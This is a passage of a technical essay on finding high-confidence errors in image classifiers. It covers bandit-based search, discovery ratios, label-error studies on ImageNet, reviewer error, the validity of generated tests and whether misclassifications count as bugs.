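The first phase divides these inputs into groups. The algorithm starts from many short descriptions, each a combination of conditions on the inputs' features. It selects descriptions one at a time until every input belongs to a group. It favors descriptions that cover many inputs not yet in a group, provided those inputs resemble one another in both features and confidence and differ from the other groups.

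The second phase decides which group to sample next. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm first requests a label for one random input from each group. After that, it gives each group i a total,

$$\bar{u}(i) + b(i)$$

and draws the next input from the group with the highest total. The first term is the average reward so far: each error found counts as 1, minus a charge for the cost of labeling. The second is a bonus that is larger for groups with few labels, so that the search does not give up on them too early.

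Suppose the oracle has labeled ten inputs from each of three groups and found seven errors among white dogs, none among white cats and four among brown dogs. Ignoring labeling costs, the averages are 0.7, 0 and 0.4. The bonus is about 0.82 for all three, so the next input comes from the white dogs. If that group keeps producing errors at the same rate, its bonus shrinks and the algorithm switches to brown dogs after about 14 more labels.

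The algorithm removes each labeled input from the pool, so a group's early results become less representative of the inputs that remain. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give older results less weight as the group shrinks. For example, a label obtained when the group had 50 inputs left has a weight of 0.8 when 40 are left.

They tested the method on four collections:

- 10,000 sentences from film reviews, labeled as positive or negative;
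- 10,000 sentences about films, labeled as subjective or objective;
- 50,000 Amazon reviews, with training on electronics and testing on books;
- 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, with only black dogs and no black cats in training.

For the two sets of film sentences, subgroups were removed from the training data to create blind spots. The search could label 20% of the confident predictions in the critical class.

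The grouping concentrated the errors, as intended. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is lower when a few groups contain most of the errors. It was 32–37% lower than when they assigned the same inputs to groups at random. On the photographs, the full method collected more reward than sampling at random, choosing the least confident predictions, or choosing the inputs least similar to the training data. The main results are for decision trees, which are simpler than neural networks.

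These tests favor the method, because removing a whole subgroup from training produces the clustered errors that it looks for. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that if the available features cannot distinguish the errors, no algorithm will beat a blind search. The tests also allow many labels. In the earlier example, 20% of the accepted inputs would be 1,824 labels, and even a random audit of that size would find about 91 of the 454 errors.

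### Errors that the confidence score already predicts

A search can find many confident errors without revealing anything new about the classifier. Maurer and Bennette (2018) point out in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* that if the scores are accurate, 35% of predictions with a confidence of 0.65 should be wrong. A search that concentrates on scores just above the threshold will therefore find many errors, but perhaps no more than the scores imply.

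They propose comparing the errors found with the number that the scores imply. If Q is the set of inputs that the oracle labeled and c(x) is the confidence for input x, the standardized discovery ratio is

$$\text{SDR} = \frac{\text{errors found in } Q}{\sum_{x \in Q} (1 - c(x))}$$

If a search labels 100 inputs with a confidence of 0.7 and finds 30 errors, the ratio of errors found to errors expected from the confidence scores is 1. If a second search labels 100 inputs with a confidence of 0.95 and finds 20 errors, the ratio is 4, because only 5 were expected. The second search found fewer errors, but it showed that the confidence scores for its inputs are far too high.

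Such a region can exist even in a network whose scores are accurate on average. Suppose 1,000 predictions all have a confidence of 0.95 and 50 are wrong, as the scores imply. If 40 of the errors fall in one group of 100 inputs, that group has an error rate of 40% and a ratio of 8. A check of the overall average would miss this group because the other 900 inputs have an error rate of only 1.1%.

Maurer and Bennette designed a search that rewards confident errors more and spreads its queries across the inputs. With 100 labels, the search did about as well as earlier methods on the two sets of film sentences, where the classifiers were most overconfident just above the threshold. On the cat and dog photographs, its median ratio was 1.6 times that of the bandit algorithm.

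Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, made the test harder by first calibrating each classifier on separate data. On two of three image collections, the bandit algorithm and other earlier searches found errors at about the rate that the classifier's scores implied (a ratio close to 1), as did random sampling. On the third collection, where the training photographs were in color and the test photographs in grayscale, the searches found errors at nearly twice the implied rate.

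Bennette and colleagues propose a search that measures how much an adversarial change must alter each image to change its prediction, then compares this with the typical amount for images with the same confidence score. The search sends images that need unusually little change to the oracle first, because their predictions may rest on fragile cues. On the cat and dog photographs, its first 20 labels revealed about four times as many errors as the confidence scores implied, and its first 50 revealed more than twice as many. Many of the first errors were dogs with light fur or against a light background, which the classifier labelled as cats.

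The falling ratio suggests that the method is best at finding the first examples of a weakness. The method also requires running the classifier many times on altered copies of every image. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extended it to other numerical data by training a second network to imitate the classifier's confidence and using that network to work out the alterations.

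Maurer and Bennette's objection is sound as a standard for search methods, but the expected errors can still do harm. An operator who accepts predictions at a confidence of 0.95 will still act on a wrong answer one time in 20. The operator can plan for that rate and check it with a random audit, but nobody has planned for a group of predictions with an error rate of 40%.

### Complaints, later outcomes and second models

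People discover some errors without searching for them. Attenberg and colleagues distinguish processes that eventually reveal the truth from those that do not. A cardholder usually reports a fraudulent payment that the bank's classifier missed, so the bank gets the correct label without paying a reviewer. But if a classifier passes a hate-speech page as harmless, the company may never find out. The delay before the correct label is known varies greatly between applications.

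Complaints are a biased sample of errors because they come only from people who notice an error, care about it and know where to report it. If 2% of the 454 accepted errors led to a complaint, the operator would receive about nine. Nine complaints could also come from only 18 errors if half were reported. Without knowing the reporting rate, an operator cannot estimate the error rate from complaints or conclude from a lack of them that errors are rare. Each complaint is still valuable as an example of an error that raised no alarm.

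A second model can be used to find suspicious predictions before anyone is harmed. The operator runs both models on every accepted input, and a person reviews the inputs on which they disagree. If each input has one correct label, at least one model must be wrong whenever they disagree.

In the earlier example, the network gets 304 of the 8,968 accepted in-distribution inputs wrong. Suppose a second network makes the same mistake on 182 of these 304, gives a different answer on the other 122, and also disagrees with 300 of the first network's correct predictions. A reviewer then has 422 disagreements to label, and 122 of them reveal an error by the first network. The reviewer finds one error for every 3.5 labels, compared with one for every 29 or 30 in a random audit.

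Disagreement between the models does not reveal the 182 mistakes they share. Networks trained on the same data are likely to share mistakes, since they learn from the same wrong labels and misleading backgrounds and lack the same subgroups. A model with different training data should help more than a retrained copy of the first. Attenberg and colleagues are skeptical of using disagreement within a group of models to choose what to label, because they think it concentrates on visibly uncertain cases and so tends to miss confident mistakes.

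### How often people found failures that monitoring missed

Two studies from 2026 examine how silent failures were found in deployed AI systems. Both mainly concern systems built on language models, so they offer only indirect evidence about classifiers with out-of-distribution detectors.

In *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents (53%) triggered no monitoring alert and were found only through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The incidents come from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press.

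The 53% is a rough figure. Bajaj alone judged which incidents were silent. A second person checked the type of failure for 20 incidents, but not whether an alert had fired. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of the evaluation system itself, which Bajaj defines as silent. Without that category, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, which involved accounting software, not AI. Failures that caused serious harm and were eventually discovered are more likely to appear in public records, so the number that remain hidden cannot be estimated from those records.

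*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) follows one personal-assistant system for eight weeks and documents 22 silent incidents, which lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the system's output as an ordinary user caught about 70% of them, while more than 4,000 automated tests and 827 further checks kept passing during most of the incidents. In one case, an error message got into the material a language model was summarizing, and the model turned it into what looked like an ordinary daily summary, confidently reporting a crisis at a software company.

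Wu studied only incidents that had a silent phase, so the 70% describes how people found silent failures, not how often failures are silent. The figure is also approximate and comes from one system, and many of the incidents involved skipped deployment steps or misread files rather than wrong predictions.

Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the system's automated audit, as it stood beforehand, would not have fully caught any of them. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of cause. In 13 of the 15 cases, the checks added afterwards would block at least half of the failures of the same class. Wu's team also began setting aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as users would, and these readings continued to find more silent failures than the automated checks did.

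## What a human reviewer can and cannot settle

A search or an audit produces suspected errors, which are inputs where the network's prediction conflicts with a label, a complaint or another model's answer. A person then has to look at each input and decide what went wrong, and often the network is not at fault.

### Four verdicts

Three of the examples below are ImageNet photographs from *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) by Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues. The fourth comes from *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) by Riccio and Tonella, who call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's list.

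1. The network is wrong. It called pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle.
2. The reference label is wrong. The label was "bee" and the network answered "fly". The insect was a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly.
3. More than one label is defensible. The label was "tape player" and the network answered "cassette", which was also correct.
4. The input is not a valid case of the task. Someone gives a picture of a car to a classifier that knows only animals.

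Only the first and fourth verdicts confirm an accepted error. The fourth also means that the detector should have rejected the input.

Reviewers can reach the fourth verdict too quickly. In another of Vasudevan and colleagues' photographs, the network predicted "hamster" for a chinchilla. ImageNet has no chinchilla class, but the photograph's reference label was "syringe", so a correct answer was available and the network was wrong.

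### The remaining mistakes on ImageNet

By 2022 the best networks matched the ImageNet label on about nine photographs in ten. Vasudevan and colleagues studied the remaining mistakes using a subset of about 20,000 photographs for which earlier reviewers had recorded alternative correct labels. A large vision transformer still gave an apparently wrong answer on 676 of them.

Nobody had previously reviewed the network's answers for 221 of the 676 apparent mistakes. Five reviewers judged each of these separately, then discussed every photograph on which they disagreed. The majority decided, and a tie counted as "unclear". In 140 of the 221, they found that the network was right or that the reference label was wrong. They then re-examined the cases that had already been reviewed and overturned some of the earlier decisions. In total, 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%) turned out to be correct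 answers, unclear cases or the result of a bad label.

That left 378 real mistakes. The reviewers rated about 40% of these (about 23% of the original 676) as major, meaning that anyone who understood the class definitions would see the error at once. Most of the others were subtler, such as confusing two similar dog breeds. A second network gave similar results. Of 198 answers that nobody had reviewed before, 92 were correct or had a problematic label.

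Discussion mattered because sometimes only one reviewer had found the decisive evidence. In one case, the network labeled a yellow car "taxi" although it had no obvious taxi markings. The reviewers recognized a bridge in the background, identified the city, and found pictures of its taxis with the same car model and license plates, which showed that the network was right.

A person working alone without such help is less reliable. In an earlier study, the best human labeler was correct on 95.4% of the photographs of animals and other organisms, while the transformer was correct on 97.4%. The person did slightly better on objects, at 99.0% against 98.1%. One person's opinion about a species of lizard is therefore not strong evidence that the network is wrong.

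Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed only photographs where the network disagreed with the label, so they missed any wrong label that the network also predicted.

### How often reference labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated label errors in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels were unlikely according to a trained model's predictions. Five paid workers then checked each flagged example, or each example in a sample of those flagged for the two largest test sets. The original label counted as an error if fewer than three workers supported it.

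| Test set | Estimated label errors |
|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 10.12% |

The average over all ten was at least 3.3%. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm did not flag.

On ImageNet, a majority of workers did not choose the original label alone for 2,916 of the 5,440 flagged photographs. A majority preferred the model's suggestion for 1,428 of these, accepted both labels for 597 and rejected both for 293. No answer had a majority for the other 598. A reviewer who could only choose between "network right" and "network wrong" would have had to put many of these photographs in the wrong category.

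A newer and more thorough study, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), roughly doubles the ImageNet figure. Its seven trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 validation photographs from scratch.

| Result | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class present, original label right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several classes present, original label among them | 15,279 | 30.6% |
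| Original label wrong, another ImageNet class present | 4,150 | 8.3% |
| No ImageNet class present | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last two rows together give an error rate of about 12%. Some of these errors were obvious, such as a suspension bridge labeled "pier". Others took research, as when the team traced a photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah to correct its label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder". A few cases can't be settled. For example, white cream on a person's skin could be sunscreen or body paint, and the background supports only a guess.

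When a label is wrong, the network's prediction can also be wrong, so a reviewer has to check the two separately. Among the 2,763 photographs with a single class and a wrong original label, the most accurate network that Volkov and colleagues tested named the correct class only 36% of the time. For the rest, it repeated the wrong label or gave another wrong answer.

### Why suspected errors attract bad labels

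Label errors are much more common among suspected mistakes than in the collection as a whole. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new ImageNet labels to find that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong overall. The share was 28% among photographs that one standard network appeared to get wrong, and 61% among those that all 66 networks in one group appeared to get wrong.

Guo explains the pattern with a short formula. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, f the share of all photographs that a search flags, and c the share of wrongly labeled photographs that it flags. The share of wrong labels among the flagged photographs is then

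$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

For the 66 networks, f is 3.8%, so c is about 21%. The search flags about a fifth of the wrongly labeled photographs but less than 2% of the correctly labeled ones. When the predictions of many good networks all differ from a photograph's label, the label is the first thing to check.

Of the photographs that all 66 networks failed on, another 26% had a correct label but showed several labeled objects. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labeled object that none of the networks recognized, and these are the clearest shared failures.

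Even careful relabeling can be disputed. Guo compared the new labels with an earlier relabeling of the same photographs, and the two agreed on only 86% of the photographs about whether the original label was right.

### When people disagree about a label

A single reference label does not show how many people would have chosen it. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduces CIFAR-10H, a collection of 511,400 human judgments on the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10, about 51 for each.

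Singh and Pakrashi (2026) report in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* that people were unanimous on only 35.7% of these photographs. On another 50.4%, people disagreed but eight networks all gave the same answer. Singh and Pakrashi interpret this as a warning that networks are confident where people see ambiguity.

That reading is too strong for CIFAR-10H. If each of 51 people has a 2% chance of a slip on a clear photograph, the chance that all of them agree is 0.98⁵¹, or about 36%. Careless clicks alone could therefore produce the observed figure. The average disagreement was also low, roughly what two dissenters among 51 people would produce. Of the 5,044 photographs on which the networks agreed and people did not, most of the networks were wrong on only eight.

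But some of the disagreement is real. Dissenting votes tend to be between similar classes, such as cat and dog or deer and horse, whereas random slips would be spread across all the classes. The evidence is stronger for photographs of facial expressions, the other collection that Singh and Pakrashi studied. At most ten people labeled each face, so if they slipped 2% of the time, they would all agree on at least 80% of the faces, but they did so on only 28%.

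A confidence threshold does not remove the images that people disagree about how to label. Singh and Pakrashi kept only the CIFAR-10H photographs that a set of networks classified with average confidence above 0.95. Disagreement among the networks nearly vanished, but average disagreement among people fell only from 0.075 to 0.057, on a scale from 0 to 1. A detector based on softmax confidence would therefore accept many images that people disagree about.

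### Is the input a valid case at all?

This question matters most for inputs generated by a program. Test generators alter or synthesize images until a network's prediction changes, then report the result as a misclassification. This assumes that the original image's label still applies to the new one.

Riccio and Tonella checked this assumption with 220 human assessors and five generators. Each generator produced 100 images of handwritten digits and 100 of house numbers, and four also produced 20 ImageNet-style images each. Every one of the 1,080 images was meant to show either the digit 5 or a pizza. Two assessors judged each image, either choosing a class or answering that the image did not belong to the task.

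| Task | Average share judged valid | Average share of valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96% | 79% |
| House numbers | 81% | 38% |
| ImageNet | 88% | 93% |

Validity alone does not confirm a misclassification, because a valid image may no longer show the original digit. For house numbers, the assessors judged 90% of the images from one generator, Sinvad, to be valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed a 5. Many had become clearly readable as another digit, and a network that read the new digit correctly had made no mistake. The assessors confirmed at most about six of Sinvad's 100 reported misclassifications on house numbers.

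These percentages exclude images on which the two assessors disagreed about validity. They disagreed on about a quarter of the house-number images, so the results omit the hardest cases. The ImageNet figures also come from only 80 images.

Riccio and Tonella also used two OOD detectors to judge validity automatically, and the detectors agreed with people 78% of the time. They rejected nearly all the black-and-white house numbers that one generator produced, although people found most of them readable. They also accepted all of Sinvad's ImageNet images, including some that people saw as an incoherent patchwork. A detector's result therefore can't replace a person's judgment of validity.

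People also misjudge whether an image is OOD, even for ordinary photographs. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several collections that researchers used as OOD tests for ImageNet. Objects from ImageNet's classes appeared in 59.5% of the sampled images from a collection of places and 57.0% of those from a collection of plant, animal and fungus species. For example, a photograph filed under "hayfield" shows hay, which is an ImageNet class. A detector that accepts this photograph is correct, but the test counts it as a missed OOD input.

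### When the oracle is wrong

Most work on human feedback assumes that the person is always right. Kapugama (2025), in *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning*, allows for wrong answers when testing ordinary programs that take numbers as input. A person marks the program's output as passing or failing for up to 20 test cases, and a small classifier learns from these answers to recognize the bug. With so few examples, even one wrong answer can make the classifier less accurate.

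Kapugama's method, IsoNoise, looks for answers that the rest of the data contradicts. It works as follows:

1. For each test case, it retrains the classifier 20 times without that case, adding a slightly altered copy each time.
2. It counts how often the retrained classifiers disagree with the person's answer. A case with more than 15 disagreements becomes a suspect.
3. It trains a new classifier on the remaining cases. If this classifier contradicts the person's answer to a suspect case, or predicts that the case fails, the person sees the case again.
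4. Whenever the person corrects an answer, the process starts over.

On most of the 552 faulty programs tested, IsoNoise found more than 67% of the wrong answers. It usually needed only slightly more questions than there were wrong answers.

Kapugama simulated the human reviewer in these tests by flipping correct answers at random and assuming that the reviewer was always right when asked again. Real reviewers are more likely to err on difficult images, and to make the same mistake twice. The results support the idea of sending suspicious labels back for another look, but the 67% figure does not apply to image classifiers.

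Reviewer error matters a lot for accepted predictions because few of them are wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks 2,000 accepted predictions, of which 5% are wrong, as in the earlier example, and misjudges 5% of both the right and the wrong ones. The reviewer will flag 95 of the 100 wrong predictions, but also 95 of the 1,900 right ones, so half of the flagged predictions will be right.

| | Reviewer reports an error | Reviewer reports no error | Total |
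|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction really wrong | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Prediction really right | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| **All** | **190** | **1,810** | **2,000** |

Half of the 190 reported errors are false, even though the reviewer is right 95% of the time. The apparent error rate is 9.5%, almost twice the true rate. If a team retrained the network on these reports, half of the new labels would be wrong.

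In general, if p is the true share of errors in the batch and r is the reviewer's error rate, the share of reports that are real is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)r}$$

When r is 5%, this share is 16% if 1% of the predictions are wrong and 86% if 25% are. A targeted search that raises the proportion of errors in the batch therefore also makes the reviewer's reports more trustworthy.

The calculation assumes that reviewers are equally likely to err in either direction, but they may not be. Guo gave one annotator a set of images whose correct verdicts were known. The annotator missed 4 of the 14 wrong labels but never called a correct label wrong. A reviewer like this produces few false reports and underestimates the error rate.

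Known cases of this kind also make it possible to correct the estimate. If the reviewer misses a share m of real errors and wrongly reports a share a of correct predictions, an observed rate q implies a true rate of

$$p = \frac{q-a}{1-m-a}$$

With q at 9.5% and both error rates at 5%, the formula returns the true 5%. It corrects only the total, so it cannot identify which 95 reports are false. It also needs enough known cases. When Guo corrected for the annotator's misses, an estimate of 41% rose to 57%, with an uncertainty range from 40% to 90%.

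### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to ask more people. For the batch of 2,000, suppose every reviewer has a 5% error rate and their mistakes are independent.

| Procedure | Judgments needed | Real errors reported | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 2,000 | 95 | 95 |
| A second reviewer must confirm each report | 2,190 | 90 | 5 |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 6,000 | 99 | 14 |

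Confirming the reports is by far the better choice. It adds 190 judgments and removes almost all the false reports, but misses about five more errors. Three full reviews make sense only if a missed error is very harmful.

Human judgments of easy images are cheap. Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 for 200 judgments, so 6,000 would cost $45 at that rate. Those were quick decisions about tiny photographs in ten everyday classes, and a radiologist or a snake specialist costs far more.

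Extra reviewers help less when they share a misconception. If most people mistake a sidewinder for a horned viper, a majority vote will confirm the mistake. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, for closely related categories, one expert's label was better than the average of ten labels from untrained workers.

Reviewers should also be able to answer "cannot tell", because a forced choice would hide their doubt. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) records this answer alongside the classes. For one vehicle, 69% of the weight went to "van", 8% to "truck" and 22% to "can't solve".

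Marking images as unclear makes the result less precise. Guo's annotator marked 60 of 200 images from one difficult collection as unclear. Of the other 140, 10% had a wrong label. The share of wrong labels among all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how the unclear images are counted.

Unclear cases can go to experts, who may research the image and discuss it, as Vasudevan and colleagues did. This is slow. Their 221 new cases required 1,105 individual judgments before any discussion began. The process is practical if only the disputed cases reach the panel.

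AI models can supplement human reviewers, but they are not yet dependable on their own. When GPT-4o's answer differed from that of Volkov and colleagues' trained annotators on a set of difficult images, the annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer about half the time. Guo tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On photographs that networks often failed on, 86% of the labels that both models rejected were in fact wrong, and the models found 68% of the wrong labels. On Volkov and colleagues' difficult images, they found only one (7%) of the wrong labels that the human annotator had identified.

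### What the image alone does not reveal

Even a reviewer who judges the label correctly may not know whether the input was in-distribution. A reviewer with the class list can see that it does not include chinchillas, but cannot tell from a photo of a dog at night whether the training data contained night scenes. Without that information, a confirmed mistake could be either an in-distribution error or an out-of-distribution input that the detector missed.

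To find out why the network failed, Vasudevan and colleagues retrieved the ten training photographs most similar to each misclassified photograph. In one case the network had answered "dishwasher" for a photograph with no visible dishwasher. Eight of the ten similar training photographs showed cluttered dishes and no machine, which suggests that the network had learned to associate dishes with the label. A reviewer who saw only the misclassified photograph could have confirmed the mistake but could not have found this explanation.

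## Whether such an error is a bug in the network

Whether a wrong prediction is a bug in the network depends on what the developers required of the network and on what caused the error. Many people would call it a bug once a reviewer had confirmed the error and found in the log that the detector accepted the input, but one such error doesn't establish either the requirement or the cause.

### Bugs, faults and failures

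*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, defines a machine learning bug as any imperfection that causes "a discordance between the existing and the required conditions". The imperfection can be in the training data, the code developers write to train the network, or the software library that code uses. The required conditions can concern correctness, robustness or privacy.

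Reliability engineers distinguish failures from faults. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which is a wrong state inside the system that may or may not lead to a failure. By these definitions, a wrong prediction that the detector accepts is a failure, because it reaches the user. If the detector rejects the prediction and the fallback works, the error does not become a failure.

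When a network labels a cow on a beach "camel", the wrong label is the failure and the network's reliance on sand is the fault. The fault lies dormant while every cow stands on grass, but it can produce hundreds of failures once cows appear on beaches. The fault has to be "adjudged or hypothesized" by somebody, because the log contains only failures.

In ordinary code, an engineer can often point to the bug. Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, reproduce a question that a developer posted on a programmers' forum about a badly performing classifier. The developer had trained it with a formula meant for yes-or-no questions, although the network had to choose one class from a list. The fault is in one line of the program, which the developer can correct. A misclassified photograph does not reveal such a line, and Morovati and colleagues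 note that an incorrect classification does not necessarily indicate a fault. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that this is because no network can guarantee complete accuracy. Even the researchers who built Arachne, a tool for repairing networks, doubt that "fault" is the right word.

DeepMind (2019) uses "bug" more broadly, for any behavior inconsistent with a system's specification. The standard testing glossary reproduced by imbus, a software-testing company, likewise defines a defect by a product's failure to meet its requirements or specifications. On these definitions, whether a wrong prediction is a bug depends on how the developers wrote the requirement. Each confirmed error on a valid input violates a requirement to give the right class for every valid input, but no single error violates a requirement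 to give 99 right answers in 100. SEBoK's *Failure (glossary)*, from an online guide to systems engineering, quotes a standard under which failure also depends on the specification, since a component fails when it does not perform a required function "within specified limits".

Often nobody has written the requirement down. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), which uses automated driving as its example, lists the lack of a requirements specification among the characteristic problems of machine learning models. Developers instead have labeled examples, which show what a right answer looks like but not how many wrong answers are tolerable.

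### The argument for calling it a bug

The case for "bug" usually runs like this:

1. The network is responsible for in-distribution inputs.
2. This input is in-distribution, since the detector accepted it.
3. The output is wrong.
4. So the network is defective.

The claim that the network is responsible for in-distribution inputs is reasonable. Developers train and test it on such inputs, and an OOD detector is supposed to accept them, so nothing else in the system is meant to catch the network's mistakes on them. Berend and colleagues, who also study how to test networks, regard in-distribution errors as the relevant ones. But a network can be responsible for a kind of input and still be allowed some mistakes on it.

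Acceptance by the detector is weaker evidence that an input is in-distribution when the network's prediction is wrong, because the network errs on every unknown-class input and on few in-distribution ones. In the earlier example, 98% of accepted inputs are in-distribution (8,968 of 9,118), but only 67% of accepted errors are (304 of 454). If the detector accepted 65% of unknown-class inputs instead of 30%, the share of accepted errors that are in-distribution would fall to 48% (304 of 629). Someone who wants to show that an accepted error is in-distribution has to compare the input with the training data and find out how the developers collected that data.

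An apparent mistake also needs checking because it may be a correct answer or the result of a bad label, as Vasudevan and colleagues found.

Even if all of this is true, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that a sound network would have been right. The network in the example makes 380 errors on 9,500 in-distribution inputs. If each error proved a defect, a network that made one error in a million inputs would also be defective, and the word would no longer separate good networks from bad ones. Some errors are also unavoidable, like those on indistinguishable photographs of lakesides and basins, and an error that the best possible classifier would also make is no evidence that this network is defective.

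A wrong output can come from a fault outside the network. Zhang, Harman and colleagues describe low accuracy as typically a combined effect of the data, the training code and the library, and say that errors can grow or disappear as they pass from one to the next. If a network classifies a viola as a violin because labelers confused the two, the fault is in the labels. Avižienis and colleagues also count failures caused by a specification that describes the system's function badly. A class list that separates "lakeside" from "basin", when the application needs only "water", would be a fault of that kind.

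The argument does show that the system failed once on a kind of input it was meant to handle, which is a reason to look for a fault.

### Valid inputs and meaningful failures

Someone who wants to keep the word "bug" can reply that failures on in-distribution inputs still deserve more attention than failures on nonsense. This idea underlies distribution-aware testing, in which testers generate or keep only test inputs that resemble the training data.

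Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, start from a comparison with ordinary programs. A booking program first checks whether the user has typed a real date and returns an error message if not. Testers can therefore judge its main logic on valid dates alone. A classifier usually has no such check and no way to answer "invalid". Dola and colleagues conclude that the requirement should cover valid inputs only. If V is the set of valid inputs, f the network, Ω(x) the correct label and ε the tolerated error rate, they require

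$$\Pr\big(f(x)=\Omega(x) \mid x \in V\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

This requirement limits the rate of errors on valid inputs, so an error on an invalid input does not count against it, and a single error on a valid input does not violate it. Distribution-aware testing therefore supports the claim that the network should handle in-distribution inputs correctly, but not the inference that a single failure is a defect.

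The formula also helps to locate a problem. In the earlier example, the network gets 380 of 9,500 in-distribution inputs wrong, or 4.0%, which is within a limit of 4.5%. If the operator applies the same limit to all accepted predictions, the system exceeds it, with 454 of 9,118 wrong, or 5.0%. The excess comes from the 150 unknown-class inputs that the detector accepted, so a better detector may be the right repair.

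Dola and colleagues tested how much the distinction matters in practice. They applied three test generators, of the kind Riccio and Tonella examined, to eight networks for handwritten digits and house numbers. To check validity, they trained a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild the training images and gives a low probability to images it rebuilds badly. It classified an average of 42% of the generated tests as invalid, and 100% of those from one generator, DeepConcolic. A developer who treated every reported misclassification as a bug would spend much of their time on images that are not real cases of the task.

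They then built the check into another of the programs, DeepXplore, so it searched for images that were both misclassified and probable. The new version found more than five times as many valid tests for the handwritten-digit networks and 1.6 times as many for the house-number networks. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

The results depend heavily on which model is used to check validity. For three of the four handwritten-digit networks, the autoencoder rejected 36% to 46% of the images that the program DLFuzz produced, and for the fourth it rejected less than 1%. A different model, PixelCNN++, rejected all of them. So the same failing image can be a meaningful failure under one validator and irrelevant under another. Dola and colleagues had set both validators' thresholds on a much easier problem, telling digits from clothing or from ordinary photographs. Even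 on that problem, the autoencoder for house numbers accepted 6.2% of the photographs.

In this work, "valid" means probable according to a model, whereas Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person can label it. The two judgments often differ. A valid image may also no longer belong to its original class, so passing the validity check does not replace a human oracle.

Dola and colleagues propose a "defensive" network, which puts an OOD detector in front of the classifier. Testers would test the classifier on in-distribution inputs and the detector on a much wider range. This makes it clearer which part failed, because an in-distribution error counts against the classifier and a missed OOD input counts against the detector. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) argues that distribution-aware testing helps with repairs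 by finding more meaningful faults, but cannot guarantee a network's safety.

### Who answers for an expected error

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) examines how the statistical view that every classifier makes some mistakes can become an excuse. The paper returns to four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum, one of its co-authors, described in 1996. One barrier was the word "bug". Developers spoke of bugs as natural hazards of any large program, so calling an error a bug excused the people who made the system rather than accusing them.

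Machine learning has given developers a second excuse, because many experts regard misclassification as a feature of the method, not a bug. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer detector that is 94% accurate, which would give about 600 wrong results among 10,000 patients. The developers can say that they expected those errors and, if the system performs worse than promised, attribute the shortfall to a bug. Cooper and colleagues warn that someone could switch between the two explanations, so that no one ever accounts for a particular missed tumor.

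Their objection is strong when applied to the 6% error rate. Statistics explains why a classifier makes some errors, but not why this one makes six in a hundred. People chose the training data, decided that 94% was good enough, and put the system into use without a second reader for every scan. Cooper and colleagues attribute such a margin of error to human decisions and warn against treating it as a fixed property of the system.

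An expected overall rate can also hide unexpected errors. Suppose the system is right for 96% of 9,000 patients with light skin and 76% of 1,000 patients with dark skin. It is then right for 9,400 of the 10,000 patients, or 94%. The developers can truthfully say that the system meets its target, although it is wrong for almost one in four patients with dark skin.

The objection does not show that each of the 600 errors is a defect, and Cooper and colleagues don't claim that it does. They want someone to be accountable for the harm, which is separate from diagnosing the network. One remedy they discuss is strict liability, under which the party best placed to prevent a harm compensates the victim even if nobody proves faulty behavior. Under such a rule, a developer could owe a patient compensation whether or not the network had a bug.

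Cooper and colleagues also recommend standards of care, meaning agreed practices such as audits at each stage of development. These standards change which errors developers can plausibly call unavoidable. Many researchers designed training methods to counter unfair treatment of some groups rather than accept it as the natural result of biased data. Similarly, if a routine audit would have revealed the 24% error rate among patients with dark skin, the developers can't dismiss those errors as bad luck.

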